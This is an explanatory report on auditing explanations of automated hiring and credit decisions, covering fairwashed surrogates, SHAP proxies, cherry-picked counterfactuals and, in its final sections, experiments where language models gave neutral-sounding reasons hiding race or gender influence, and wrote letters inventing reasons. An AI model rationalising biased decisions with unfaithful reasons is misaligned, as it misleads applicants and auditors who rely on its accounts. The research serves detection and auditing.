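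The score is also noisy in small samples. In the example with 200 applicants, if the misleading surrogate had accepted 3 rather than 1 of the 40 men the software rejected, its score would have fallen from 0.275 to 0.200. In a sample of that size, an honest surrogate with 90% agreement would score about 0.04 on average by chance alone. A sensible way to set the threshold is to fit many surrogates to the same decisions, optimizing only for fidelity, and see what scores they get.

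A high score can arise without any intent to deceive. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted surrogates to imitate black boxes as closely as possible, using data on income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending, and the surrogates still fitted some groups worse than others. For a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was up to 13.5 percentage points below average. Training decision-tree surrogates on equal numbers from each group did not reliably solve the problem. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) also describes large differences between groups as a possible sign of fairwashing, but notes that an imperfect surrogate will always show some difference.

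FRAUD-Detect compares two groups on one measure of fairness, the parity gap. An auditor with five racial groups would have ten pairs to compare, and so more chances of a false alarm. Shamsabadi and colleagues say that extending the test to more than two possible decisions, or to fairness measures that use people's real outcomes, would require further assumptions.

Unfair software can also get a low score. A one-rule surrogate matches the career-gap screener perfectly and so scores zero, but that rule rejects far more women than men.

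### Comparing a surrogate with the alternatives

An auditor can also ask what other surrogates the company could have offered. Researchers use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models of a given type that perform within a small tolerance of the best one. For surrogates, performance means fidelity. If the set contains surrogates with very different parity gaps, the company should explain why it chose the one it offered.

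In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that logistic regression surrogates showing less than half of the system's unfairness still had a fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on Bank Marketing, 90% on a credit card dataset and 81% on COMPAS. Fidelity was about as high for people whose records were not used to fit the surrogate. Testing fidelity on new applicants is good practice, but these results suggest it will not reliably expose a misleading surrogate.

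The auditor can use the same idea as a check by fitting a range of surrogates and recording the gap each one shows. Suppose those with at least 89% fidelity show gaps of 2 to 18 points, and the company supplied the one with a 2-point gap. The company may have a good reason, but the auditor should ask for it. For rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules, *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) describes a way to find the whole set of such surrogates and calculate the exact range of gaps. For most other types of model, the auditor has to settle for a sample or a search.

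Newer measures of fidelity can have the same weakness as the old one. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) rebuilds a system's predictions from the explanation alone, then measures how well they match the system's actual predictions on unseen data. This is a demanding test of how much information an explanation contains. It also exposed faults in some established quality measures, two of which scored a deliberately damaged explanation higher than the intact one. But the score is an average over everyone, so it could still hide opposite mistakes about men and women.

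### Where the test cases come from

All these checks depend on which applications the auditor uses. Most people who complain about hiring software are applicants it rejected. With only rejected applications, an auditor can calculate F but not T, because T describes accepted applicants. Complainants therefore also need records from accepted applicants.

A surrogate's average error can also depend on cases that matter little to the person asking. LIME fits a local surrogate, which imitates the system only for imaginary applicants similar to one real person. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which most of the sampled cases were relatively far from the case being explained, and the surrogate matched the system better on those cases than on closer ones. The paper recommends checking the surrogate's error on the case itself as well as the average.

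If the company supplies all the decisions, the auditor has to trust that applicants really received them. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies solely on the company's interface cannot detect answers altered to meet the fairness threshold, however many queries the auditor makes.

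The proposed remedy is to compare some of the company's answers with a source it does not control, such as the decisions that users see. The two sources do not have to match perfectly, provided the auditor knows how often they would disagree if the company were honest. In an experiment on the Adult Income data, the auditor guessed people's sex from their names with 94.2% accuracy. By cross-checking 127 of 750 queries, the auditor detected the altered answers 70% of the time. The auditor must estimate the accuracy of the guesses from independent data, because a company that supplied the estimate could pass off its alterations as ordinary errors.

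### Cryptographic proofs about explanations

Companies often refuse to show auditors their models, citing trade secrets. Cryptography can provide some assurance without disclosure. In ExpProof, a system Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) designed for LIME explanations, the company first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one model without revealing the model. With every decision, the company then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model, again without revealing it.

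As described earlier, LIME relies on random samples and can give a different answer each time. ExpProof addresses this by having the company and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two together determine the samples. The company therefore cannot run LIME repeatedly and keep the answer it likes best. In the main tests, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, which is tiny by current standards.

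The proof guarantees that the company followed the agreed procedure, but not that the procedure produces a faithful explanation. Yadav and colleagues say the proof cannot rule out a model trained to produce harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions. An applicant could receive valid proof that an explanation was calculated correctly, even though the explanation omits the reason for the rejection.

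Other cryptographic schemes certify the fairness of the model rather than the explanation. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a certificate may hold only for the audit data, so auditors need fresh data independent of the model and its training.

### Using a readable model instead

Some researchers would do away with surrogates. They argue that if a decision is important enough to need an explanation, the organisation should make it with a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a well-known case for this in 2019. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) takes the same view of high-stakes decisions based on tables of data, on the grounds that post-hoc explanations may not reflect the model's reasoning.

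An auditor's work would be much easier if the readable model made the decisions itself, because it should then reproduce all of them. A surrogate with 90% fidelity mispredicts the software's decision for one applicant in ten, and any suspicious case could be one of those errors. But if the published rules are supposed to be the ones the employer's software uses, and they accept Ruth when the software rejected her, something else influenced the decision, such as a hidden rule, a human override or a mistake in the data, and that one case is enough to justify an investigation.

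The employer should train the readable model directly on the original data rather than use a surrogate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that surrogates that closely matched a neural network's predictions could still lose the network's accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted less accurately than a linear model trained on the original data.

Using a readable model can reduce accuracy, by an amount that varies with the data. *XNNTab* (2025) compared three black boxes with three readable models on seven datasets, using macro F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that gives every outcome equal weight. The best readable model came within 0.02 of the best black box on six datasets, and slightly beat it on one of those six. On the seventh, it scored 0.878 against 0.942. One of the readable models was a new kind of neural network that the paper introduces.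 Ordinary decision trees, which are more familiar to most auditors, scored between 0.016 and 0.19 below the best black box. An employer has to test both kinds of model on its own data to find out how large the loss will be.

Readable models have other drawbacks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce especially compact models took much longer to train. A company may also object that publishing a readable model reveals its business secrets or shows applicants how to game it.

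*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the company keeps its readable model private and gives each person a partial explanation that is always true of the model. In tests on three credit and loan datasets, everyone who matched such an explanation received the stated outcome, while LIME explanations used the same way had false-positive rates of 3% to 20%. These partial explanations are more accurate, but they can still leave out a part of the model that disadvantages women. Applicants can't check for this because they see only part of the model, so an auditor would need to see all of it.

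A readable model can also discriminate, for example by using the rule "Reject everyone with a career gap". But its readability lets people see the rule, argue about it and look for a replacement. They may well find one, because Rashomon sets exist for decision models as well as for surrogates. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model picked at random from such a set may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory one. According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), companies can make their models much fairer by searching the set deliberately, and should allow as much loss of accuracy in that search as their business can accept.

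## Checking the reasons given to one applicant: feature scores and counterfactuals

Ruth is more likely to get feature scores or a counterfactual than a surrogate model. Neither gives an auditor acceptance rates to compare with the software's, so the auditor has to find out how the method produced the explanation, then check that explanation against what the software does when Ruth's details change.

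### What LIME and SHAP compute

LIME explains a single decision in four steps:

1. Create imaginary applicants by varying Ruth's details.
2. Run them through the software and record the decisions.
3. Give more weight to the imaginary applicants who most resemble Ruth.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted decisions, usually keeping only a few inputs. Its coefficients are the scores.

Suppose the software accepts men with at least five years of experience and women with at least seven. Ruth has five, so it rejects her. We can fit a linear model to six equally weighted versions of Ruth, with four, five or six years of experience and either sex. The software accepts only the men with five or six years. In the best-fitting model, being a woman lowers the chance of acceptance by 67 percentage points, and each year of experience raises it by 25.

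The scores depend on how much LIME varies the real applicant's details. When the altered versions range from one to nine years of experience, LIME gives being a woman a score of minus 22 points and each year of experience plus 16. Ruth's sex then counts against her as much as 1.4 missing years of experience, compared with 2.7 under the narrower range. Under the software's actual rule, it counts as much as two missing years.

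SHAP, as explained earlier, compares Ruth with a background group and averages each input's effect over the possible combinations. The scores add up to the difference between Ruth's output and the group's average. With two inputs, the formula is:

score for input 1 = ½ × [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(2)]

Here v is the software's expected output given only the inputs in brackets. Different versions of SHAP define v differently, and the choice of definition can determine whether a protected attribute appears in the explanation.

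### How two versions of SHAP disagree

Suppose the software uses only the applicant's sex, giving every man a 1 (accept) and every woman a 0 (reject). The application also asks whether the applicant belongs to a women's professional association, and in this group of applicants every woman does and no man does. Half the applicants are women, so the average output is 0.5.

Popoola and Sheppard define v as the average output among people who share the known inputs. Everyone who shares Ruth's membership is a woman, so her membership alone predicts a rejection. Another version of v fills in the missing inputs with values from randomly chosen people, even if the resulting combination never occurs. Combining Ruth's membership with a random applicant's sex gives an average output of 0.5, the same average as when none of her inputs are known.

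| How SHAP fills in missing inputs | v(none) | v(sex) | v(membership) | v(both) | Score for sex | Score for membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From people who share the known inputs | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| From anyone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

SHAP attributes the result equally to sex and membership when it fills in inputs from people like Ruth, but entirely to sex when it fills them in from anyone.

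Now suppose the software ignores sex and uses only membership. It still rejects every woman and accepts every man. Filling in from similar people still gives sex and membership −0.25 each, although the software no longer uses sex. Filling in from anyone gives sex a score of zero and membership −0.5. A reader could take that zero as proof that sex played no part, even though the software rejects every woman.

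An auditor who knows the applicants' sex can therefore check for a proxy by calculating both versions. If sex scores zero when the missing inputs come from anyone, but not when they come from similar people, the software is probably using a proxy for sex. The auditor still has to decide whether the proxy is a legitimate qualification.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that observed data cannot establish whether a model treats groups differently in its reasoning unless the auditor adds assumptions about what causes what. The two systems above show why, since they make the same decision about every real applicant. An auditor who can submit invented applications can tell them apart by inventing a man who belongs to the women's association. He would pass if the software used sex and fail if it used membership.

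Hinns and colleagues note that a biased model can have LIME and SHAP scores that look unbiased. A low score for sex therefore can't replace testing the decisions with matched pairs.

### Whether the scores reveal biased predictions

Feature scores may still help an auditor decide which decisions to examine. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this on models that label online comments as toxic or harmless. They used a matched-pair test, replacing the race, gender or religion mentioned in a comment with another and measuring how far the model's estimated probability moved, rather than just whether the label changed.

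They then used 16 variants of attribution methods to score each word in the original comments. If the scores reveal bias, the comments whose group words score highest should also be the ones whose results change most after the swap. For comments about race, the table shows the correlation between the group words' scores and the change in results, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect one. BERT is an older language model that the researchers trained for the task, and Qwen3-4B is a small chat model whose output was yes or no.

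| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (hide a word and see how far the output moves), ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion, keeping direction | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention (weights inside the model) | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient size (sensitivity to small changes in a word's internal representation) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works from samples) | 0.21 | 0.02 |

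The best methods are useful for sorting cases. Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions by the gradient score of the racial words in each input. Swapping the race moved the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half, compared with 0.09 in the bottom half. Asking the model directly was far less useful. It flagged 86 of the 4,000 answers as influenced by bias, but swapping the race moved the probability less in those 86 than in the rest.

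KernelSHAP did badly on both models, which is a poor sign for the methods applicants are most likely to encounter. But the study did not include LIME, and its results on comments may not apply to the tabular data for which companies often use SHAP.

Researchers commonly test the faithfulness of an attribution by hiding the words it ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Wang and colleagues found that this test poorly predicts which methods detect bias. On BERT, DecompX had the best faithfulness results but a correlation of only 0.40. Occlusion without direction had the highest correlation, yet hiding its top-ranked words barely affected the predictions. The usual test covers all the words in a comment and measures the effect of removing them, whereas the bias test measures the effect of replacing one group with another. An auditor should therefore choose a method by trying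 it on software with a known bias.

The scores also failed to identify the fairest of several models. Swapping the groups in 200 to 500 comments and measuring the change directly was more reliable. If sex has a smaller score in one vendor's hiring software than in another's, the auditor cannot conclude that the first product is fairer.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small study with six human annotators and 48 comments about race. The annotators saw the word scores and rated from 1 to 5 how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with the measured bias at 0.43 when they saw occlusion scores without direction, 0.40 with attention and 0.25 with KernelSHAP. The correlation was −0.08 for a method that multiplies each input by its gradient. A variant of that method got the highest marks for being easy to understand, but its correlation was 0.12.

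These figures are rough because they are based on only 48 comments. Treating each comment as one observation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.64 for the best result. The study also had no comparison group that rated the predictions without seeing scores, so its results don't show how much the scores helped.

All of this depended on knowing which words to look for. Detection worked about as well when the researchers cut their list of gendered words from 222 per gender to a handful of pronouns, so the list need not be complete. But an auditor who checks a CV only for "he" and "she" could easily miss a proxy for gender that contains neither word.

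### Finding proxies through sufficient reasons

A proxy can be a combination of facts that look harmless separately. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) propose finding such combinations by looking for a sufficient reason, which is a set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the other details are. Every fact in the set is necessary, so removing any one of them would end the guarantee.

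To find a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision, a program starts with everything the system knows about the applicant and removes one fact at a time. After each removal, it searches for a possible applicant who shares the remaining facts but would get a different decision. If it finds one, it puts the fact back.

Sonna and Grastien demonstrate this on a simplified version of the German Credit dataset with ten yes-or-no inputs. The model rates one of their applicants, a man named Yahya, as a good credit risk. A sufficient reason for his rating is that he is older than the median applicant, his savings are not in the most common category, his last credit was short, he wants to buy a car and he is single.

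Gender does not appear in that list, but the reason fits only men because the data contain no single women who want to buy a car. Sonna and Grastien call a reason a "factor of proxy discrimination" if it omits the protected attribute but every real person it fits has the same value of that attribute. They count a decision as biased if every sufficient reason for it either includes the protected attribute or is a factor of proxy discrimination. Removing the facts in a different order can produce a different reason, so an auditor would have to find all the sufficient reasons.

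They also prove that whenever such a proxy exists, two systems can make identical decisions about all real people even though only one of them reacts to a change in the protected attribute alone. The software that used sex and the software that used association membership were such a pair. A test that changes only the applicant's sex would flag only the software that used sex.

Sonna and Grastien flag Yahya's rating but then judge it fair, because a woman who is not single and has the same age, savings and credit-length categories also gets a good rating. This conclusion assumes that she and Yahya are equally creditworthy. The method does not determine whether they are, so a lender and a rejected applicant could disagree about who the right counterpart is.

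The proposal has so far been demonstrated only on a very small model. The program requires access to the model itself, not just its answers, and the rule about single women comes from a dataset of 1,000 people that may have missed some single women. The test is also all or nothing, so the career-gap screener would pass because some men have gaps too. An auditor could relax the test by comparing the share of women among people who fit a reason with the share among all applicants.

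### When some groups get worse explanations

Feature scores can be less accurate for some groups than for others, even when nobody chose them to mislead. Balagopalan and colleagues measured LIME's fidelity, meaning how often its linear models matched the decisions they were supposed to explain. For a neural network that predicted bar exam results, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below average. The gap was 6.9 points on income data and less than one point on the intensive-care and reoffending data. When the system was a logistic regression, which suits LIME's linear models better, the largest gap was 2 points.

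SHAP had no such gaps when it used every input, because its scores always add up to the system's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, and they grew as the number of inputs fell. A rejection letter that lists only the top three factors limits the explanation in the same way. The worst-served group was not always the minority, so an auditor should check every group.

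*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) tested six explanation methods on three datasets. It found that differences in explanation quality between groups were more likely with complex underlying models and with certain methods, including SHAP. This is compatible with Balagopalan and colleagues' result because the study also measured other qualities, including how stable an explanation is and how many inputs it uses.

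Companies may also have a language model turn SHAP scores into a readable letter, which can introduce more errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested this with five language models and 400 people who had received unfavourable decisions about credit, employment or education. The models were given each person's details and three largest SHAP scores, and wrote an explanation of up to 250 words. The researchers then compared the explanations with the scores.

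GPT-4o mini correctly stated whether a factor had helped or hurt 71% of the time, compared with 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its mistakes affected women more than men. In a Saudi employment dataset, having one to five years of experience helped everyone who had it, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. About 53% of the women had that much experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, the model got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

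Some models invented reasons when the scores provided none. For a third of the students in one dataset, all three main factors counted in their favour, yet two Mistral models presented favourable factors as risks. GPT-4o mini told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few. These letters are rationalisations, since the scores contradict the reasons they give.

None of the 19 differences in accuracy between groups involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, the two most accurate models. Better models may therefore remove these differences, and newer ones already exist. But accuracy did not prevent differences in what the letters covered. For 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants in a law school admissions dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that race and gender had played no role. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as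 white, their rate fell to 10%.

The disclaimers used up part of the 250 words. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 14.7% of the factors outside the top three when the model was given the applicant's race, compared with 28% when it was not. Withholding protected attributes removed most differences of this kind but made GPT-4o mini less accurate about women. It stated 84% of their details correctly when it was not given their sex, and 96% when it was. Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend auditing the letters separately from the scores, and comparing versions in which the language model is given the real protected attribute, a changed one or none.

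### Choosing among counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check than a set of feature scores, because the auditor can make the change it describes and resubmit the application. But as Ruth's case showed, several counterfactuals may be true for the same applicant, and the company chooses which to send.

Hinns and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The bank's method finds five sets of changes, each of which would have got her the loan. The table shows how many details each set changes and how far the result is from her real application.

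| What she would have needed | Details changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 and to be a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| €30,000, a permanent job and to be 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| €26,000, a permanent job and to be 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| €35,000, to be a man and to be 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| €30,000, a permanent job, to be a man and to be 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

Suppose the bank's rule is to report the counterfactual that changes the fewest details. It should tell the applicant that she would have got the loan as a man earning €28,000. To avoid mentioning gender, the bank instead sends her a letter saying, truthfully, that she would get the loan if she earned €26,000, found a permanent job and waited a year.

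Changing only her income to €28,000 would be a shorter explanation, so if the list is complete, that change is not enough. In that case, the bank would reject a woman on €28,000 but accept an otherwise identical man. A matched pair built from her real application would not reveal this difference, because the bank would reject both the woman and the man on €25,000. The auditor can find it by raising the income step by step for both sexes and noting the income at which the bank first accepts each one.

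The bank could also defend its letter by changing the rule. In the distance column, income and age are scaled from 0 to 1, and a change of gender or job type counts as a full 1. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 for the man on €28,000 and √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 for the letter the bank sent, which is the smallest of the five. This measure is standard, so the letter looks like the product of a sensible rule, even though the bank picked the rule after seeing the results.

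Hinns and colleagues call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it is not ranked first under the procedure the company actually uses. That procedure includes the models, the search methods, the ranking rule and a rule for breaking ties. In the loan example, three of the counterfactuals each change three details, so without a tie-breaking rule the company could choose freely among them. Frequent ties suggest the ranking rule is too coarse.

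The definition assumes that the procedure is sound and that the company chose it without regard to the results. Otherwise a bank could adopt the rule "never mention gender" and follow it perfectly, and the definition would not count this as cherry-picking. The bank could reasonably defend the rule on the grounds that advice to change gender is useless to an applicant, but the letter is also supposed to explain why the bank rejected her. A company could serve both purposes by sending the applicant something she can act on and giving the auditor the top-ranked counterfactual when every input is allowed to change.

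### How much an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which determine what an auditor can check. With full procedural access, the company hands over its model, code, ranking rule and random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. With partial access, at least one of these is missing, such as the model or a seed. With explanation-only access, the auditor has just the letters.

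They tested full access on the Adult income dataset. Their imaginary company used a common tool called DiCE, which replaces a person's inputs with random values from other people's records. It starts with one input and then changes more until the decision changes. The company ran DiCE with ten seeds to get ten candidate counterfactuals per person, then secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or family relationship.

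When the company claimed to report the closest counterfactual, checking ten people was enough to show that some of those it reported were not the closest available. When it claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, checking the first ten people revealed no problem, but checking the first 100 revealed eight for whom a counterfactual with fewer changes existed. Counterfactuals often tie on the number of changes, so a company can hide its preference by choosing among the tied ones.

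If 8% of cases would reveal that a company is hiding bias, a random sample of ten misses all of them 43% of the time (0.92<sup>10</sup>). An auditor needs to sample 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 2% of cases would reveal it, the auditor needs 149.

With partial access, the auditor might treat low-quality explanations as a warning sign, on the theory that a company that discards some candidate explanations will end up with worse ones. Hinns and colleagues found that random variation can hide this effect. They ran DiCE with 50 different seeds for the model and 50 for the search, once with all inputs allowed to change and once with the sensitive ones fixed. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the restricted search produced explanations with fewer changes on average. DiCE stops at the first change that works, so restricting its inputs can keep it from making pointless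 changes. Switching between versions of DiCE made more difference than changing the seed.

Hinns and colleagues show that if a company says nothing about its model or explanation method, some combination of the two could have produced any explanation it sends, so the letters alone reveal very little. Applicants can check more if the company discloses even a little. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear model, and two rejected applicants compare letters. One was told that a higher income would have got the loan, and the other that a lower income would have. In a linear model, raising income moves every applicant's score in the same direction, so the bank's account cannot be true.

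### Fixing the procedure in advance

Since auditors can rarely spot a selected explanation afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the company's choices beforehand. Their advice and the examples above suggest the following procedure:

1. Before it explains any decisions, the company gives the auditor the exact model, search method and settings. If the search has a limit, the company states it as a number of attempts rather than a time, because a faster computer would search further.
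2. The company states its ranking rule, including how it scales each input, and a tie-break. It lists any inputs that the search may not change and gives a reason for each.
3. The auditor or a regulator chooses the random seeds, so that the company cannot try several and keep the most flattering.
4. The auditor draws a random sample of explanations that the company has sent, large enough to catch rare discrepancies, and reruns them. With the same model, settings and seeds, the results should match exactly.
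5. The auditor repeats the search with new seeds and with every input open to change, and records how often a protected attribute or a likely proxy appears.

The last step can expose an unusually favorable seed. Suppose sex appears in 10% of the explanations when the auditor uses new seeds, but in none of the 50 that the company sent. With an ordinary seed, the chance that sex would be missing from all 50 is at most about 0.5% (0.9<sup>50</sup>).

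The same approach works for feature scores. For SHAP, the company would fix the version, the background group, the number of samples and the number of inputs it reports. For LIME, it would fix how it creates and weights the imaginary applicants. Fixing these choices stops the company from changing them for each awkward case, though the choices themselves may still be wrong.

An exact match in step 4 proves that the stated procedure can produce the explanation, but not that the company tried no others. The company could have tested 20 combinations of method and ranking rule on last year's applicants, then registered the one that mentioned sex least often. All its explanations would be reproducible, and the other 19 combinations would be missing from the records.

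A single better-ranked counterfactual proves that the company did not follow its stated rule, but no practical number of matches can rule out unreported alternatives. Hinns and colleagues therefore want each industry to agree on standard methods and ranking rules, which would leave companies with fewer choices.

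## Experiments on language models that give neutral reasons for biased hiring decisions

If Ruth's employer screens applicants with a language model, she may get a paragraph of reasons instead of feature scores or a counterfactual. An auditor can't check that paragraph by rerunning a search, because the model writes it without running one. But researchers can change one detail of an application, see whether the decision changes, and read the reasons the model gives each time.

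Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) popularized this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as worked examples whose correct answer was always (A). The cues changed many answers, but the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned them. On questions about social stereotypes, the models also justified stereotyped answers with reasons other than the stereotypes.

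A year later, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could pass standard bias tests and still make stereotyped recommendations. On one such test, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions by responding that it lacked enough information. But when the researchers asked it to match a Black and a white candidate with an executive job and a secretarial job, it tended to suggest the secretarial job for the Black candidate.

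### Adding realistic details to a hiring test

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took real résumés from IT workers and changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They then asked language models whether to interview each applicant. Every request included one of four anti-bias instructions:

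- a short reminder that discrimination by race, gender or pregnancy is illegal
- a stronger warning that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision in either direction
- a request to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary job requirements
- a long statement of fairness principles, which warned against favouring any group, even with good intentions.

The race gap averaged 2 percentage points or less in all seven models tested when the request included few other details. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for the open-weight model Mistral Small rose from 2 points to nearly 12, in favour of Black applicants. With the short legal reminder, Mistral Small selected 44% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants for interviews, a selection-rate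 ratio of 0.67.

All the substantial gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks thought the diversity language on Meta's careers page might be the cause, but gaps of similar size remained after they removed it. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

They also tried asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision, and adding a rule that only about the top 10% of applicants should get an interview. The table shows the race gap in favour of Black applicants, in percentage points, averaged across the four anti-bias instructions.

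| Model | Yes or no, few details | Yes or no, Meta details | Reasons first, Meta details | Reasons first, Meta details and top-10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Karvonen and Marks conclude that asking for reasons eliminated the gap and that the top-10% rule brought it back. Gemini's figures fit this well, but GPT-4o still had a 4-point gap when asked for reasons, and the rule hardly changed it. The Claude figures are harder to interpret because the first two columns are for Claude 4 Sonnet and the last two are for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

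A small gap in percentage points can also be a large relative difference when few applicants get interviews. Under the rule and one of the anti-bias instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of white applicants. The gap was about 6 percentage points, but white applicants were half as likely to get an interview.

### What the models wrote about 63 changed decisions

Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o to check whether the models' reasons mentioned race or gender. They checked the settings in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had statistically significant gaps, and found no mentions.

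The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length before answering. In the setting they chose, it accepted Black applicants more often than white applicants, and women more often than men, by 10 to 11 percentage points. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. None of the model's reasoning about these résumés acknowledged either one.

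One of the 63 came from an IT specialist with a military background. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the experience was mostly in government but the skills were transferable, and it recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it wrote that his mostly government and military experience might keep him out of the top tier, and it rejected him. Both responses also criticized the résumé's format.

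Each set of reasons is plausible, and the model did not invent any facts about either applicant. It described the same background as a minor concern for one and a serious weakness for the other.

Although the search found no mentions of race or gender in 63 cases, the model could still mention them in up to 4.6% of such cases (1 − 0.05<sup>1/63</sup>, at the 95% confidence level). If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding none in 63 would be 0.95<sup>63</sup>, or about 4%. These calculations treat the résumés as independent and assume that the search caught every mention, including indirect ones.

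The 63 changes also can't all be attributed to race or gender. The collection contained at most 120 résumés, so more than half changed outcome, which is more than gaps of 10 or 11 points require. As with the repeated medical cases described earlier, some of the changes were probably random. If so, the model's reasons correctly omitted race and gender in those cases. The average gaps show that race and gender influenced some of the decisions, but not which ones.

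### Evidence from inside the models

Karvonen and Marks also looked for the missing factor inside the models. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, meaning a pattern that is stronger in texts about one group than in texts about another. Karvonen and Marks used such directions to make a model treat applicants as if they had the same race and gender:

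1. They ran the model on short invented scenarios about people of different races and averaged its activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, scaling each number by how much it usually varies. This gave the direction for race. They found the direction for gender in the same way.
3. They calculated the midpoint between the two groups along each direction.
4. As the model read a real résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoints and left everything else unchanged. They did this at every layer and for every piece of text.

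Suppose texts about Black people average 4 along the race direction and texts about white people average 2. The midpoint is 3. If one version of a résumé has a value of 3.8 and the other 2.1, the edit sets both to 3, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell them apart.

With Meta's details, the edit reduced Mistral Small's race gap from nearly 12 points in favour of Black applicants to less than 1 point in favour of white applicants. Across all the models and settings tested with the edit, the average gaps fell below 2.5 points and were typically under 1 point. Some individual gaps were larger. For example, Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one anti-bias instruction.

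These results suggest that the models' internal information about race and gender caused much of the original gap. They are stronger evidence than a search of the written reasons, because changing that information changed the decisions. But Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open-weight models, and the reasons they searched for mentions of race and gender came from commercial models, so no model in the study provides both kinds of evidence.

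The edit may also have changed more than the models' treatment of race and gender. With Meta's details, Gemma 3 12B accepted 48% of white applicants and 59% of Black applicants before the edit, and about 67% of each after it. If the edit had only removed the effect of race, the new rate would more likely have fallen between the two original ones. Mistral's results are easier to explain, since the edit mainly lowered the acceptance rate for Black applicants to about the rate for white ones. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

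The gap also persisted in another test, in which Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added one line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's details, the four open-weight models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 2 to 8 points on average.

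The colleges may differ in prestige as well as in the race of their students. But Karvonen and Marks had found the race direction using texts that did not concern these colleges, and the same edit still reduced the average gaps to about 2 points or less. This makes race a more likely explanation than prestige alone. Because the college's name was the only clue to race in the application, a search for words such as "Black" or "white" in the model's reasons could miss the relevant detail.

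### Whether asking for reasons reduces bias

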